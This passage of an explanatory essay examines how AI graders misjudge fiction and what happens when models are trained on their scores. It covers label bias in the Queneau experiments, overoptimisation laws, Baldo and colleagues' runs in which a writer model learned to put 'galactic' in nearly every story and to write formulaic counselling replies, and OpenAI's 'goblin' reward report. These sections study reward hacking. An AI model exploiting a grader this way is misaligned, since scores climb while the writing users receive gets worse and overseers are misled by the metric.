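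Predictability can't fully explain what graders overrate, though. The GPT models preferred writing like Heilig's sentence about the haemorrhaging corpus, which must be much harder to predict than a sentence about a man walking in the rain. Perhaps literary vocabulary raises a judge's score more than predictability does when someone asks it about literary quality. Or words like "eschaton" and "void" may become easier to predict once a passage has begun in that style.

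A developer can test whether a grader overrates predictable text by having someone reword a story to make it less predictable to the grader without changing its meaning or quality. Readers would confirm that the two versions are equally good. If the grader still scores the reworded version lower, the likely cause is that it favors predictable text.

Self-preference is also easy to confuse with good judgement. A model that writes better stories than its rivals is correct to rank its own first. Separating the two requires an outside standard. Suppose models X and Y each write a story for the same 100 prompts, and expert readers prefer X's story in 60 of the pairs. As judges, X picks its own story in 75 pairs, and Y picks X's story in 45.

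| Judge | Pairs in which X's story wins | Difference from the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60 | – |
| Model X | 75 | 15 too many |
| Model Y | 45 | 15 too few |

Each model overrates itself by 15 pairs. Without the experts, the developer would see only that the two judges differ by 30 pairs, which would also happen if X were a perfect judge and Y a very biased one. Adding more AI judges might not help, because they may all overrate machine prose in general.

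### Changing only the author's name

An author's name is the easiest feature to change, and any effect it has is not due to the text. Haverals and Martin used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book from 1947 that tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and one in Cockney dialect, and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plain opening version in each of the same styles.

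In spring 2025, 556 people and 13 language models read these pairs and chose the version that better matched the named style. Some judges saw no author names, some saw correct names, and some saw swapped names, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

| Labels | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
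| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' choices by 34.3. Each of the 13 models' choices moved further than people's did on average. The two groups chose similarly when they saw no labels, so the AI judges' larger shift was a response to the labels.

The original labels, "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" and "Human-written, by Queneau", were slightly biased against the AI because Queneau is famous. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the experiment on the AI judges with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". Both times, the shifts were about as large as with the original labels.

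One of the 30 styles, the lipogram, has a rule that anyone can check: the text must avoid a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's version never uses it, while GPT-4's uses it nine times. AI judges chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs with the correct labels and in 23 of 36 when it had a human author's name on it. GPT-4o Mini's output even praised the text for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". People chose GPT-4's version less often when it had the human name, with the count falling from 12 of 31 to 6 of 33. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people kept applying the rule while the AI judges relaxed it when they thought the author was human.

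The reasons the AI judges gave also changed with the label. On the Cockney pair, Claude 3.5 Haiku praised Wright's heavy phonetic spelling when her text had the correct label. With the labels swapped, Claude Sonnet 4 called the same spelling "nearly incomprehensible". After the swap, the share of AI judges choosing GPT-4's version rose from 23% to 90%. Developers may therefore learn very little about why a grader chose a text by reading its explanations, since it can give reasons for either verdict.

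Swapping the labels affected people more than the AI judges on at least one style, a version in a "feminine" voice, where it moved people by about 21 points and the AI judges by about 8. In a second study, 14 models each wrote all 30 styles and judged one another's versions against Queneau's. They chose the machine version 39.9% of the time with correct labels and 65.7% with swapped ones, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-4's writing. It varied a good deal between pairs of models, from a shift of 70 points to a slight preference for text labeled as AI.

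Haverals and Martin think that the models absorbed people's prejudice against machine art in training, including from the preference data that developers use to shape their behaviour. That is plausible, but the experiment measures the bias without testing where it came from. The task was also narrow, because choosing the better example of Cockney is different from choosing the better text.

Politis' *Η πολυτέλεια της ανθρώπινης υπογραφής*, a Greek-language column, describes an experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg in which 1,682 Americans each read one story of about 1,000 words. Each story was labeled as written by a person or by ChatGPT, and the label was correct only half the time. Readers gave higher ratings to stories labeled as human-written, whoever had written them. Overall, they rated GPT-4's stories higher than those written by people, but the experiment used only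 three of each.

Authorship labels and self-preference can push a grader's scores in opposite directions. Llama favoured machine stories when authorship was hidden, but it was one of the judges in the Queneau experiment that marked machine texts down when authorship was disclosed. A test of self-preference that shows authors' names could therefore miss the bias completely. If a grader rewards apparent human authorship during training, a writer model could earn a higher score by adding an invented byline or biographical note.

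Removing the name may not be enough for a famous text, because the grader may still recognize it. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for grading literary narratives, has a model grade the same work in two ways, once from the story without its title or author and once from the title and author alone. In the second case, the scores can come only from what the model has learned about the work's reputation. If the two sets of scores differ, the text must be affecting the grade. If they match, the result is ambiguous, since a good book with a good reputation should score well both ways. Unpublished stories avoid the problem because they have no reputation.

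### A small test set

A developer can put several of these checks into one set of texts. It should start with a paragraph that readers already think is good. This invented one is 58 words long:

*Ewan lit the lamp at six and went down to make supper. He took four potatoes from the sack, remembered, and put two back. While the others boiled he wrote up the log: wind west, sea moderate, one ship. At nine the supply boat called to ask if he needed anything. He said he had plenty of potatoes.*

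The padded version has the same events in 107 words:

*At six o'clock in the evening, Ewan lit the lamp, as he did every evening, and then went down the stairs to make himself some supper. He took four potatoes out of the sack where he kept the potatoes, remembered, and put two of the four potatoes back into the sack again. While the other two potatoes were boiling in the pot, he wrote up the log for that day: wind west, sea moderate, one ship. Later on, at nine o'clock, the supply boat called to ask him if there was anything at all that he needed. He said in reply that he had plenty of potatoes.*

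The over-decorated version is also 107 words long, so a comparison with the padded one separates ornament from length:

*Ewan woke the lamp at six, a golden heart in ribs of stone, and sank like an anchor towards supper. He drew four potatoes from the sack's dark mouth, remembered, as a bell remembers its bronze, and laid two back like sleeping children. While the others danced in their boiling ballroom, he inked the log: wind west, sea moderate, one ship, small as a comma in the sea's sentence. At nine the supply boat called, its voice a silver thread in the velvet dark, to ask if he needed anything. He said, and the words fell like coins into a well, that he had plenty of potatoes.*

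The senseless version keeps every word of the over-decorated one but moves the nouns around:

*Ewan woke the comma at six, a golden ballroom in coins of supper, and sank like an anchor towards bronze. He drew four children from the sentence's dark wind, remembered, as a ship remembers its stone, and laid two back like sleeping potatoes. While the others danced in their boiling mouth, he inked the well: bell west, voice moderate, one thread, small as a heart in the lamp's sack. At nine the supply log called, its boat a silver sea in the velvet dark, to ask if he needed anything. He said, and the ribs fell like words into a sea, that he had plenty of potatoes.*

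The reordered version keeps the original sentences and changes only their order:

*He said he had plenty of potatoes. While the others boiled he wrote up the log: wind west, sea moderate, one ship. Ewan lit the lamp at six and went down to make supper. At nine the supply boat called to ask if he needed anything. He took four potatoes from the sack, remembered, and put two back.*

The original should come first and the senseless version last. The other three belong in between, and readers can settle their order. Suppose a grader gives these scores out of 10:

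| Version | Expected place | Score | What the score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | first | 7.0 | |
| Padded | middle | 7.4 | Length alone earns at least 0.4 |
| Over-decorated | middle | 8.6 | Ornament earns another 1.2 at the same length |
| Senseless | last | 8.3 | Destroying the meaning costs only 0.3 |
| Reordered | middle | 7.0 | The grader doesn't notice that the events are out of order |

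The 0.4 for length is a minimum, because the padding also made the prose worse and should have lowered the score. The tie between the original and the reordered version is as bad a sign as the wrong rankings. The original's last line is a small joke that depends on the potatoes Ewan put back. A grader that misses this in five sentences is unlikely to detect a contradiction between a long story's opening and its ending.

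One paragraph could give an unusual result, so the developer should repeat the test with perhaps 50 paragraphs in different genres. If readers prefer the over-decorated version of 5 paragraphs and the grader prefers it for 40, at least 35 of the grader's choices are errors. Heilig's experience with his test phrases is a good reason to keep the paragraphs private.

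## What happens when a model is trained on the grader's score

An imperfect grader can still improve a model's writing because it partly rewards real quality. Selecting for its score also increases the other traits it rewards, and these become a problem as the developer selects harder. The simplest form of this is best-of-n selection.

### Choosing the best of sixteen

Suppose a model writes 16 stories for a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The grader agrees with readers on 73% of pairs, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on the Reddit stories in *LitBench*. We can estimate how good the chosen story will be if we assume three things:

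- Quality and score both follow a normal curve, which we measure in standard deviations from the average story.
- The relationship between them is linear, so a grader that is right about mediocre stories is equally right about extreme ones.
- The grader is as accurate on this model's stories as it was in the test.

The score then splits into two independent parts:

score = r × quality + √(1 − r²) × excess

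Here r is the correlation between score and quality, and "excess" is everything else the grader rewards, such as ornament or length. For two random stories, the chance that the grader scores the better one higher is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Setting this to 0.73 gives r = sin(0.23π), or about 0.661, so √(1 − r²) is about 0.750.

On average, the highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. A story with that score has an expected quality of 0.661 × 1.766 = 1.17 and an expected excess of 0.750 × 1.766 = 1.32. The chosen story is therefore much better than average, but it stands out even more for the things the grader overrates. A grader would need to be 75% accurate for selection to add as much quality as excess.

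The excess may do no harm at first, since a story with slightly more metaphors than usual can be pleasant. To illustrate what happens as the developer generates more stories, suppose readers don't mind the excess up to 1.5 standard deviations, and each further standard deviation harms the story as much as losing 2 standard deviations of quality. Both numbers are invented.

| Stories generated | Quality before the cost | Excess | Cost to readers | Net improvement |
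|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.17 | 1.32 | 0 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 1.66 | 1.88 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.14 | 2.43 | 1.86 | 0.28 |

The table uses the average excess for every chosen story. In practice, some stories chosen from 16 would already be over the limit, so the improvement would be smaller and start to shrink sooner.

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal this problem. Only about 7% of random stories have an excess above 1.5, so readers in the test would rarely see a story that annoyed them in this way, and the grader could still be 73% accurate.

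The third assumption is the weakest. The best grader that Fein and colleagues trained matched 78% of Reddit votes, which implies a correlation of 0.77. If that had held for machine-written stories, readers should nearly always have preferred the story it scored highest out of 64 to the one it scored lowest. Crowd workers did so only a little more than half the time. The same grader picked the better text in 47% to 67% of pairs on the five collections that Chakrabarty and colleagues used, which consist largely of machine text. With a correlation of 0.1, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 texts adds 0.18 standard deviations of quality and 1.76 of excess.

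### The overoptimisation law

Gao and colleagues measured how quality rises and falls in 2022, when paying people to judge enough texts would have been very expensive. They let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human readers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday requests, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then selected texts with a small model and recorded how the large one scored the results. For best-of-n, they found:

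quality = d × (a − b × d)

The distance d measures how far selection has moved the writing from what the starting model would produce. It is the square root of the KL divergence. To calculate the divergence, we take a text produced with selection, work out how many times likelier it is than under the starting model, take the natural logarithm, and average over many such texts. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

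The constant a sets how fast quality improves at the start, and b sets how quickly the improvement wears off. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, chosen for illustration, the law gives these values:

| n | KL divergence | d | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 42 | 2.76 | 1.66 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 180,000 | 11.10 | 3.33 | 0.00 |

Quality peaks near n = 42. Generating 16 texts already gives almost all of the benefit, and generating 1,000 takes far more computation for a worse result. At about 180,000, the chosen text is no better than a random one. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully on new data at 60,000.

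Reinforcement learning, which changes the writer model itself, follows a slightly different formula:

quality = d × (a − b × log d)

Because log d grows more slowly than d, quality falls more slowly with distance in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. But reinforcement learning also covers far more distance. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. Their quality was more similar when compared at the same score from the small reward model, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

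Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality fell more slowly. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger writer model made little difference to where quality peaked. A KL penalty only made quality level off earlier in training, much as stopping the run early would have, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

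They attribute most of the fall to texts that no longer resemble the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better and keep raising the score for length after the extra words stop helping. *POLARIS* likewise objects that trained reward models for stories can become outdated as the writer model's output changes.

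*Direct alignment* methods train a writer model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, so removing the separate grader didn't remove the problem. Correcting for length didn't either, and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much more a developer can gain with more preference data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Developers should therefore let the divergence grow only as fast as that logarithm. The theory treats training as a choice among random draws from a normal distribution, with limited information about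 which draw is best, much like the calculation above.

The tests used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that 500-fold increase, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons rises by only about 40%. The formula fitted the peak gains with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, where 1 is a perfect fit. The logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact shape is uncertain. With either formula, making harder training safe would take many more comparisons.

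All three studies used a language model to measure quality, and none focused on fiction. Their results make it likely that story quality will rise and then fall as training continues, but a developer can't use their numbers to choose a safe stopping point.

### A training run on short stories

Baldo and colleagues published a test on fiction in October 2026. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which its developer had already taught to follow instructions, using 12,414 story ideas from *LitBench* as prompts. The grader was the Reddit-trained reward model that Fein and colleagues had built on Llama 8B.

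The run lasted 200 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts. From time to time, Baldo and colleagues saved a copy of the model and had it write 96 stories for EQ-Bench. Another language model, GLM 5.2, marked these stories on 22 criteria, and its marks did not affect the training.

The reward model's score rose throughout the run. The EQ-Bench score rose to 58.9 out of 100, then fell to 54.8 by the last step.

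Baldo and colleagues also had the saved copies write stories for 971 prompts that they hadn't used in training. By the end of the run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

We can see how this might happen from the training rule. Suppose that 1% of the starting model's stories contain "galactic" and that the reward model gives them an extra 0.2 points. A group of 16 stories then has a 15% chance of including the word, so it will appear in about five of the 32 groups at each step. If only one story in a group has the word, that story's advantage rises by about 0.19, and the model becomes slightly more likely to write such stories. Later, when 15 of the 16 stories have the word, the advantage of the story without it falls by 0.19, so training also removes the last exceptions. Once all 16 contain it, the bonus cancels out, and the scores no longer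 make the word more or less likely.

The 1% and 0.2 figures are invented. The reward model may have been responding to something broader than one word, such as a setting in space or enormous stakes. Reddit's readers probably didn't want this. Fein and colleagues looked for story features that predicted votes and found that readers leaned slightly against extended world-building. This evidence is weak, because the features together predicted only 61% of the votes.

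The habits also spread to the reasoning that Qwen writes before each story, even though the reward model was given only the story to score. At the start of training, 1% of these reasoning passages named r/WritingPrompts, the forum that the prompts came from, and by the end 59% did. The reasoning affects the story that follows, so mentioning the forum may have helped Qwen write the kind of story that the reward model scored highly.

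### Penalties that change during the run

In a second run, Baldo and colleagues used the same reward model but subtracted points for recurring flaws as they appeared, a method they call Dynalize. Every five training steps, GLM 5.2 received 32 recent stories, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. They told it to look for flaws in the stories that had scored above their group's average, because training was about to reinforce those stories. If it found the same flaw in stories from at least two prompts, it could propose a penalty with a short description of the flaw.

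A smaller model checked every new story against the current list of penalties. The reward became:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

In the lighthouse example, story A scored 2.0 and the other three scored 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. If story A triggered three penalties and the others none, its reward would fall to 0.5 and the group's average to 0.625. Its advantage would then change from +1.0 to −0.125, so training would make it slightly less likely. Story B, which scored 1.0, would be the only story with a positive advantage, so training would make it more likely.

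When a flaw disappeared from the sampled stories, its penalty left the list, though it could return. GLM 5.2 found 15 flaws during the run. These are some of them, with the step at which each penalty began:

| Step | Flaw |
|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself |
| 15 | Garbled words and stray foreign characters in the middle of sentences |
| 25 | Stories that run far too long |
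| 40 | Stakes that grow to a cosmic scale, such as a sheep that keeps a continent from destruction |
| 50 | Sentimental endings that continue after the story is over |
| 95 | Opponents who give up their views after one short speech |
| 100 | Plots that turn into the history of a worldwide movement |
| 135 | Twists which reveal that a shameful act was secretly heroic |
| 180 | Long chains of revelations that don't move the plot forward |

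Many of these faults are in the plot, and a quick reader might mistake some of them for strengths. For example, a twist ending and high stakes both make a story sound exciting in summary. A developer who tested the grader only for length and ornament would have missed most of the faults on the list.

The run with penalties peaked at 62.1 on EQ-Bench and finished at 60.5. Late in training, its average reward model score was 10.93, lower than the other run's 12.19, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the wrong run.

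### Retraining the grader

A more obvious remedy is to correct the reward model and train again. Baldo and colleagues tried this with a second task, in which the writer model writes a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. Training on its score produced the same pattern as with the stories. On MindEval, where an LLM judge marks simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, the model peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37. With penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80.

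The run with penalties had also produced a list of 20 bad habits and many replies that showed them. Baldo and colleagues used these to make about 15,000 new training pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply had a high score and no penalties, while the rejected reply had at least one penalty. They added the pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

When Baldo and colleagues trained the writer model on the new reward model's scores, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. They report that most of the bad habits in this run were new. One was extreme brevity, with replies such as "Night." that offered the patient no warmth. The old reward model had encouraged padding, so the new pairs may have taught the new one to score short replies too highly. Some old habits also returned, including asking several questions at once and repeating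 the patient's words before asking a question.

The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, 78.48% before the retraining and 78.61% after. The reward model for stories also had an accuracy of 78%. The developers could not tell from these figures that a model trained on the scores would learn to exploit them.

The experiment tested only one kind of retraining, so other kinds may still help. An LLM's penalties decided which replies the new pairs favoured, so the reward model received no new judgements from psychologists. The reward model also stayed fixed during the next run. A developer could instead collect fresh human comparisons of the writer model's current output and update the reward model several times during training. Gao and colleagues calculate from their law that, if a and b stay the same, dividing a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model,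 adds b × d × log k to the final quality. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise concludes that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but helps less each time.

### Did the stories get worse?

The main evidence that the stories got worse comes from EQ-Bench, an AI judge whose ratings experts dispute. Surge AI criticized a version that used Claude as the judge, and we don't know how closely GLM 5.2's scores match experts' scores on the same criteria.

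The size of the decline is also uncertain. The 58.9 is the highest score among several saved copies, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. The drop is also smaller when measured to the average over the last 50 steps, 56.0, than to the final score of 54.8. There was only one run of each kind, so another run might have declined more or less.

The advantage of the penalties is also harder to trust because GLM 5.2 both proposed them and marked the stories on EQ-Bench. A writer model that loses points for whatever GLM 5.2 marks down should do better when GLM 5.2 is the judge, even if readers see no improvement. For the counselling task, Baldo and colleagues had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mark the same conversations. Scores from both models rose and then fell when training used the reward model alone, and both rated the run with penalties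 higher at the end. Baldo and colleagues didn't repeat this check for the stories. The objection applies less to the decline in the first run, because GLM 5.2 took no part in that training.

The word counts don't depend on any judge's taste, because a computer can count how many stories contain "galactic". The counselling replies showed a similar change. Almost none began with "Okay" at the start of training, but about 60% did by the end. In the run with penalties, the share grew at the same rate until a penalty for that opening took effect.

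The 971 prompts were for many different stories, so a model that uses "galactic" in nearly all of them is no longer following the prompts closely. The word is fine in a story about a space war, and counting it doesn't show whether any particular story is bad. Still, I would give this repetition more weight than a four-point drop in an AI judge's score.

Baldo and colleagues don't report using any human readers in their study. The nearest evidence comes from Fein and colleagues, whose crowd workers compared stories in a test of selection with this reward model, not training on it. A fairly inexpensive follow-up could ask readers to compare stories from the best saved copy of the model with stories from the last one, without saying which is which. Readers should see several stories from each copy, because a single story may not reveal how the copies differ.

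### Why the stories stay fluent

The stories from the end of the run were still mostly grammatical English, and the flaws that became more common were ones that can occur in fluent text. As with the lighthouse stories, fluency hardly varied within a group, so training had little effect on it.

The model can also learn these flaws without moving far from where it began. If 1% of its stories contained "galactic" at first, a model that wrote the same kinds of story but always included the word would have a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6, from the starting model. Choosing the best of 270 stories gives about the same divergence. If the starting model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing some nonsense character at a certain point, a model that always wrote it there would add 13.8 with that character alone. A KL penalty therefore discourages the character far more than the word.

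The stories were not always fluent. The garbled words that GLM 5.2 found by step 15 appeared in stories that had scored above their group's average. The reward model was trained on stories by people, which probably contained few such errors, and a good score for the rest of the story could outweigh them. The baseline that Jia and colleagues trained instead added fluent explanations and praise of its own writing after the text.

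### Repetition across stories

A reward model sees one prompt and one story, so its score can't depend on the writer model's other stories. Suppose a model writes stories for 100 prompts, and for each prompt the version with "galactic" scores 12.2 while the best version without it scores 12.0. The model maximizes its score by using the word in all 100 stories, for a total of 1,220 points instead of 1,200. Each choice is reasonable if the score is right about that story, but the collection would be tiresome to read.

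People notice this only if they read enough, which may partly explain why the experts in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues judged the machine's stories more harshly than the lay readers did. A user who asks for one story may enjoy it, but an editor who receives fifty from different people using the same model will soon recognise the pattern.

Comparing two stories doesn't reveal repetition across thousands of them. The judge can't see that a word like "galactic" appears in thousands of other stories if only one of the two contains it, and the word doesn't favor either story if both do. The training rule compares all 16 stories in a group, but only by their scores, and the reward model scores each story separately. EQ-Bench's criteria also apply to one story at a time, so the fall from 58.9 to 54.8 leaves out most of the harm that repetition does across a collection.

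Showing the grader more of the model's output helps only if the extra text exposes the problem. In another counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the writer model wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model was given the earlier replies, so it might have detected several in a row that began with "Okay". The MindEval score still rose and then fell. The reward model was shown only one patient's conversation at a time, so it could not detect that the counsellor was writing the same things to every patient.

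The part of Dynalize that proposes penalties receives 32 stories at once, so it can look across prompts, but it is more likely to catch common habits than rare ones. If 10% of stories share a habit, there is an 84% chance that it will appear under at least two of the 16 prompts in a sample. If 2% share it, the chance is 13%, so the habit will usually have time to spread before Dynalize can penalise it.

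The model that applies the penalties again sees only one story at a time, so each penalty must describe something it can recognise in a single story. This works for a flaw that is bad even once, such as an opponent who changes sides without a reason. It works less well for a word or an opening that is harmless until everyone gets it. A penalty for "galactic" would also count against the one story in a hundred that really is about a galactic empire, and a penalty for "Okay" would count against natural replies as well as formulaic ones.

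## Whether graders explain the prose of released models

Baldo and colleagues showed that one grader damaged the stories of one open model. People who complain about the prose of ChatGPT or Claude are talking about larger models, whose developers publish much less about their training. These critics usually claim that the models write worse or more alike than they used to and that training on graders' scores is the reason, but any such change could have another cause.

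### Are the models writing worse?

Some of the complaints come from inside the industry. In the winter 2027 edition of *Requests for Startups*, a list of companies that the start-up investor Y Combinator hopes to fund, Jared Friedman asks for language models that write well. He argues that current models sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025 because the rewards that make models good at code also flatten their style. He gives no measurements, and his explanation doesn't involve graders of prose, since a program can check code by running tests.

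At a developer event in January 2026, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that he agreed, said OpenAI had put coding and reasoning first, and promised that later versions would write better. Altman had little reason to invent a fault in his own product, so users had probably noticed a real decline.

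Few published measurements compare successive versions of the same model. Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, mentions one by a company called Parse, which compared four ChatGPT models' answers to the same 1,500 prompts. The newer models used the word "I'd" much more often, but this doesn't show that their writing got worse.

There is better evidence that models write alike. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Kafka, in which a man on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations ended like that. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery. Each ending is reasonable on its own, and a reader would tire of the repetition only after seeing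 several.

Xu and colleagues then measured repeated plot elements in 100 stories. They cut each story at various points, had a model continue it from each cut, and asked GPT-4 whether the story's later events also appeared in the continuations. If an event appears in a share p of the continuations, it scores −log p. An event that appears in half of them scores 0.69, and one that appears in 1 of 100 scores 4.6. The final score is an average over the cuts, with most weight on the earliest, because an event that a model reaches from the opening alone is especially predictable. Plot elements from the models' stories often came up again in the continuations, while those from the human stories rarely did.

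This comparison is a little unfair to the models. It measures how easily a model can reproduce a story, and a model writes its own stories using the same probabilities as its continuations. A fairer test would also compare 100 people's endings with one another, and some of those people would surely have the policeman give directions too. But this objection doesn't explain why GPT-4 and Llama 3 also repeated each other's plot elements.

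*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared how often models and people use particular words and phrases. Each model wrote 2,000 texts from Reddit prompts, and the researchers divided the frequency of each word or phrase in those texts by its frequency in human writing. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. After the researchers removed minor words such as "against", the phrase "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as common as in human text. Some models also wrote sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people.

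The largest ratios partly reflect how rare a word is in human writing. If people write "Elara" once in a billion words, a ratio of 85,513 means that Gemma writes it about once in 12,000 words, or once in several stories. The sentence pattern has a much smaller ratio, but it may bother readers more because it is already common in human writing.

These studies show that models repeat themselves, but not that the problem is growing. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024, so models were already repeating plots before and during the period Friedman prefers. To show a decline, researchers would need expert readers to compare writing from a company's older and newer models without knowing which was which.

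### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides the most direct public evidence that a reward changed a released model's prose. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, mostly in metaphors. The company later found that two-thirds of the mentions came from the 2.5% of responses written in an optional "Nerdy" personality. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response written without that personality.

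The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explains some of the goblins. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that mentioned neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned them.

OpenAI applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in other responses during training. The company also found many mentions of goblins in the example texts it used to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a habit more common, some of the model's outputs become training examples, and the next round of training strengthens the habit. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had the Nerdy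 personality, so a habit can outlast the reward that encouraged it.

OpenAI doesn't describe the grader that produced the reward, but it was almost certainly a language model, because scoring a personality requires some judgement of the prose. The goblins spread much as "galactic" did in the experiment by Baldo and colleagues, though they never came close to appearing in every answer.

In the audit, the grader may have rewarded playfulness rather than the word "goblin", since outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a less colourful word and scoring both versions. The company removed the reward and filtered the training examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change helped. Even so, the reward very probably contributed, given how many goblins came from the one personality it was designed for.

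Other developers have said less about how their graders affect prose. Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 describes rubric-based self-critique, in which the model grades its own answers against written criteria. Kimi K2 Instruct also wrote the overwritten story that won easily on EQ-Bench. Moonshot would have to train the same model without self-critique and compare the stories to find out whether self-critique caused the overwriting. With closed models, outsiders usually don't know which graders the developer used or how much their scores counted, so nobody outside OpenAI can check Heilig's conjecture about GPT-5.

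### What training on novels changed

Better graders would be of little use if models lacked the ability to write well. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides some evidence about this ability. In its experiment, graduates of leading American writing programmes imitated 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from a prompt with instructions and examples.

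The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (gave the finished model further training) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, separately for each one. Twenty-eight readers with degrees in creative writing and 516 general readers with a college education compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which.

The table shows roughly how often each group chose the machine's passage. The figures for prompted models are conversions of the study's odds ratios.

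| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

Trained writers went from clearly rejecting the machine's prose to slightly preferring it once the model was trained on an author's work. The median cost was only $81 per author, and training on larger collections gave no better results. If the model had been learning to write from these books, more books should have helped. It seems more likely that it could already write this well and that the books changed which style it used.

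Fine-tuning also removed many marks of AI prose. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the passages Pangram rated as more obviously artificial also did worse with the trained writers, and clichés explained part of this link.

The experiment is a limited test of writing ability. The instructions specified each passage's content in detail, and 450 words is too short to show whether a model can develop a plot. The human writers were also imitating someone else, so they may not have produced their best work. For short passages, though, the experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o's usual training limited its prose more than a lack of ability did.

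It doesn't show which part of that training was responsible, because training on novels can override habits whether they came from a faulty grader, the people who supplied its preferences, or practice on code. The general readers' judgments give some reason to suspect the people who supplied the preferences. General readers judged the prompted models' prose better written slightly more than half the time, while the trained writers chose it only about a quarter of the time. A grader that copied the general readers' judgments perfectly would therefore reward prose that experts dislike.

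General readers hardly agreed with one another about quality, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 among the trained writers. But a reward model trained on thousands of votes can still learn a weak preference that many people share, and training will then reward text that fits it in every batch. In that case, a reward model that matched the same readers' taste more accurately wouldn't help, and the developer would need to ask different readers.

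### Training for short, correct answers

Friedman's suspicion about code has some support in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026). The researchers counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading. These are the main ones:

| Feature | Example | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clause without "that" | the book the professor wrote | The reader meets a second noun before learning how it relates to the first |
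| Stacked nouns | community service honor cord | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Noun used as a verb | calendar it | The reader expects "calendar" to be a noun |
| Thing doing what people or animals do | this asymmetry bites | The reader has to find another meaning for the verb |
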